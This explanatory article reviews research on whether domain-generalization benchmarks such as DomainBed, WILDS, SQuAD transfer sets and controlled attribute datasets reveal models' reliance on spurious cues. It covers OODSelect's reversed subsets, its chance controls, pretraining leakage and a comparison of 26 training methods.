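In an audit of datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with naturally occurring shifts, all but a few failed because they showed accuracy on the line. This means that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Across thousands of models, the correlations between the two accuracies on the standard splits are 0.81 for PACS, 0.95 for VLCS and 0.89 for Terra Incognita.

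Colored MNIST can pass because it reverses the cue in the test domain, but whether it passes also depends on the training domains. When Salaudeen and Koyejo added a second reversed domain to the training data, ordinary training did much better on the test, so the test separated the methods much less clearly.

Real data can also pass if something breaks the link between the cue and the label. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would score well on a test set of treated patients but poorly on untreated ones. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change these links.

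This argument explains how the methods could tie on DomainBed even if some of them remove shortcuts, but it doesn't show that any of them do. On Spawrious, which does swap backgrounds between classes at test time, IRM still did little better than ordinary training.

### Searching for subsets where the line reverses

A benchmark could also contain harmful cues that affect only some of its test examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used OODSelect to search for such examples. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models of many designs on the same training domains. They recorded each model's accuracy on familiar data and which out-of-distribution (OOD) examples it got right. They then searched for a subset of the OOD examples, of a given size, on which models with higher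 accuracy on familiar data did worse.

Each OOD example j gets a number sⱼ between 0 and 1, which says how far it belongs to the subset. The search minimises

corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models, computed after a standard transformation of the accuracies that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

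For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few models with extreme scores can't dominate it. Camelyon appears twice because two hospitals were tested separately. CivilComments consists of online comments to classify as toxic or not.

| OOD data | Correlation on all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
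|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (LabelMe) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (one site) | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
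| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The reversal is often stronger in smaller subsets. On 30,000 of the X-rays, both correlations are −0.99. The task was to classify X-rays as normal or abnormal, and the training images came from four other collections.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold when they use ranks. They do for the X-rays, their main example, but the rank correlation is positive on PACS and the second Camelyon hospital. A few unusual models probably produced the reversal in those two rows.

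The subset sizes are also easy to misread. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This describes average accuracy on a subset, where the trend is roughly the average of the trends on individual examples. Suppose models that are better on average do much better on 23 of 100 X-rays, worse on 10, and no differently on the other 67. Leaving out the 23 gives a subset of 77 on which the trend is reversed, although these models do worse on only 10 of the 77.

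### Could chance produce these subsets?

A search through tens of thousands of examples will find some that the better models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to find the subsets, 20% to choose among the results and the last 20% to measure the correlations in the table. An accidental pattern in the first group's mistakes should disappear in the last group. On the X-rays, the reversal also weakened but remained when the two groups contained different kinds of network. This is good evidence that the larger reversals aren't due to chance in the search.

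Random subsets of the same size nearly always kept the positive correlation. When Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search separately for different subset sizes, the subsets they found overlapped more than random ones would.

They also tested the examples that models most often got wrong, to check that the examples they had selected were not just the hardest ones. The correlations were usually near zero. For very small subsets this is weak evidence, because if nearly every model fails on every example, there are few differences to correlate. In larger subsets, the hardest examples sometimes had a negative correlation too. The correlation for the 800 hardest VLCS pictures was −0.23, not far from the −0.33 for the selected ones.

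A pattern that isn't due to chance could still come from mislabeled images rather than a shortcut, and the controls don't rule this out. Better models will more often predict the true class of a mislabeled image and be marked wrong, and this would happen with new models too. The X-rays may well include many mislabeled images, given how often Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists disagreed with MIMIC's labels.

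For ordinary photographs, there is some evidence against the wrong-label explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models (models that classify pictures using text) on the same subsets without training them on the datasets. The models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the selected examples, with correlations of 0.62 on VLCS and 0.84 on Terra Incognita. If the labels were wrong, the better models of this kind should also have scored worse on the selected examples. The correlation for X-rays was 0.94, but general-purpose models may not read X-rays well enough for this to be strong evidence.

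The selected examples also give hints about the cues. At the camera-trap site, OODSelect tended to leave out daylight pictures with a bobcat in the centre, which resemble the training data, and to keep infrared pictures and ones where the bobcat was partly hidden. In the X-rays, one category of lung-lining abnormality was more common in the 55,000 selected images than in the full set (68% against 61%). The share of X-rays with no abnormality barely changed (39% against 38%), so the reversal does not come from selecting more healthy or sick patients. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what the selected pictures in other datasets had in common, the answers were inconsistent. Nobody has yet shown which cue produces most of the reversals, for example by editing cues out of the images.

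### Test domains that the model has already seen

A leave-one-domain-out test assumes that the left-out domain is new to the model, but the model may already have seen that domain in pretraining. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, ordinary training with a frozen pretrained network scored 93.2% on PACS when photographs were left out, but only 37.6% when sketches were left out. The network had presumably learned from photographs during pretraining, so they were hardly a new domain.

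*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that ImageNet pretraining can expose a model to images and category labels that resemble those in the test domain. It recommends comparing methods trained from random weights or from weights pretrained without labels.

The problem grows with the amount of pretraining data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) removed images that shared the style of particular test sets from LAION, a collection of web images. One filtered set contained natural images and another contained renditions. They trained CLIP models on these sets and found that examples in the test's style explained a significant part of CLIP's usual performance. They conclude that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization.

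If the goal is only to classify sketches, it's fine for the model to have seen many sketches. But its high score is then weak evidence of how it would do in a style missing from its training data. Training on a domain also doesn't stop a model from relying on that domain's cues, as CLIP's weakness on waterbirds on land suggests.

### Datasets that share a shortcut

In language tasks, researchers often train a model on one dataset and test it on another from a different source. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this method reveals known shortcuts in question answering. It uses models trained on SQuAD, a dataset where each answer is a phrase in a short passage. A model can often find that phrase without understanding the question, for example by picking words near those that also appear in the question.

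For each of five shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could answer and those it couldn't, and measured how much accuracy dropped on the second set. They ranked the models by average drop, ranked them again by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they agree on none.

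| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by shortcuts (τ) | Drop in accuracy after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (familiar data) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

Model rankings on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA matched the ranking by shortcut dependence slightly better than NewsQA's did. Rankings on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matched it much less well than those on SQuAD's own validation questions, and NaturalQuestions agreed with it on only about 55% of pairs of models. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could depend on shortcuts 23% more than the least dependent model did. NewsQA's overall agreement was good, so a dataset can rank models well in general and still get the top one wrong.

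The last column shows how much a new model relied on the SQuAD shortcuts after training on each dataset instead of SQuAD. All of these models learned the same types of shortcut to some extent. If a model can also score well on the test dataset by picking words near the question's words, the benchmark is misspecified even though its texts come from a different source.

Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on them almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for finding them in other models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affected the rankings. The study used only a few models and already known shortcuts, so the exact values of τ are uncertain.

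### Twenty-six methods under combined shifts

Researchers can also create a test by rearranging a labelled dataset so that the cue fails. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, using five datasets that record several attributes of each image, such as an object's shape, colour and size. In one kind of training set, an attribute matched the label in 99% of the images. In another, some values of an attribute were rare, and in a third, some were missing. Other training sets combined these problems. In the test set, every combination of attribute values was equally common, so the cue carried no information about the label.

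The study compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, including three real-world datasets, and involved training more than 100,000 models. The cue was the hardest of the three problems, and adding either of the other two made almost no difference. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods. RandAugment and AutoAugment apply random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the training images. CausIRL is meant to remove features that vary across the training data.

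| Method | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Real-world data, from scratch | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
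| CausIRL (one version) | 64.2% | 82.0% | 54.4% | 68.1% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation worked best overall. On the controlled data, it beat every other way of training a network, and most methods designed for a particular shift helped little. On the real-world data, all four kinds of augmentation they tried did worse than the plain ResNet-18 when the networks weren't pretrained. With pretraining, augmentation did well, but a vision transformer without augmentation did slightly better. Pretraining helped every method, and it usually mattered more than the choice of method.

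Augmentation may also have had an advantage in the controlled tests. In two of the five datasets, two of the three possible cues were colours, which RandAugment and AutoAugment change directly. This would work much like the random hue shifts that removed the cue from Colored MNIST, and it wouldn't help with cues the augmentations don't change. But augmentation raised accuracy even when training and test data had the same distribution, so part of its benefit was unrelated to shortcuts.
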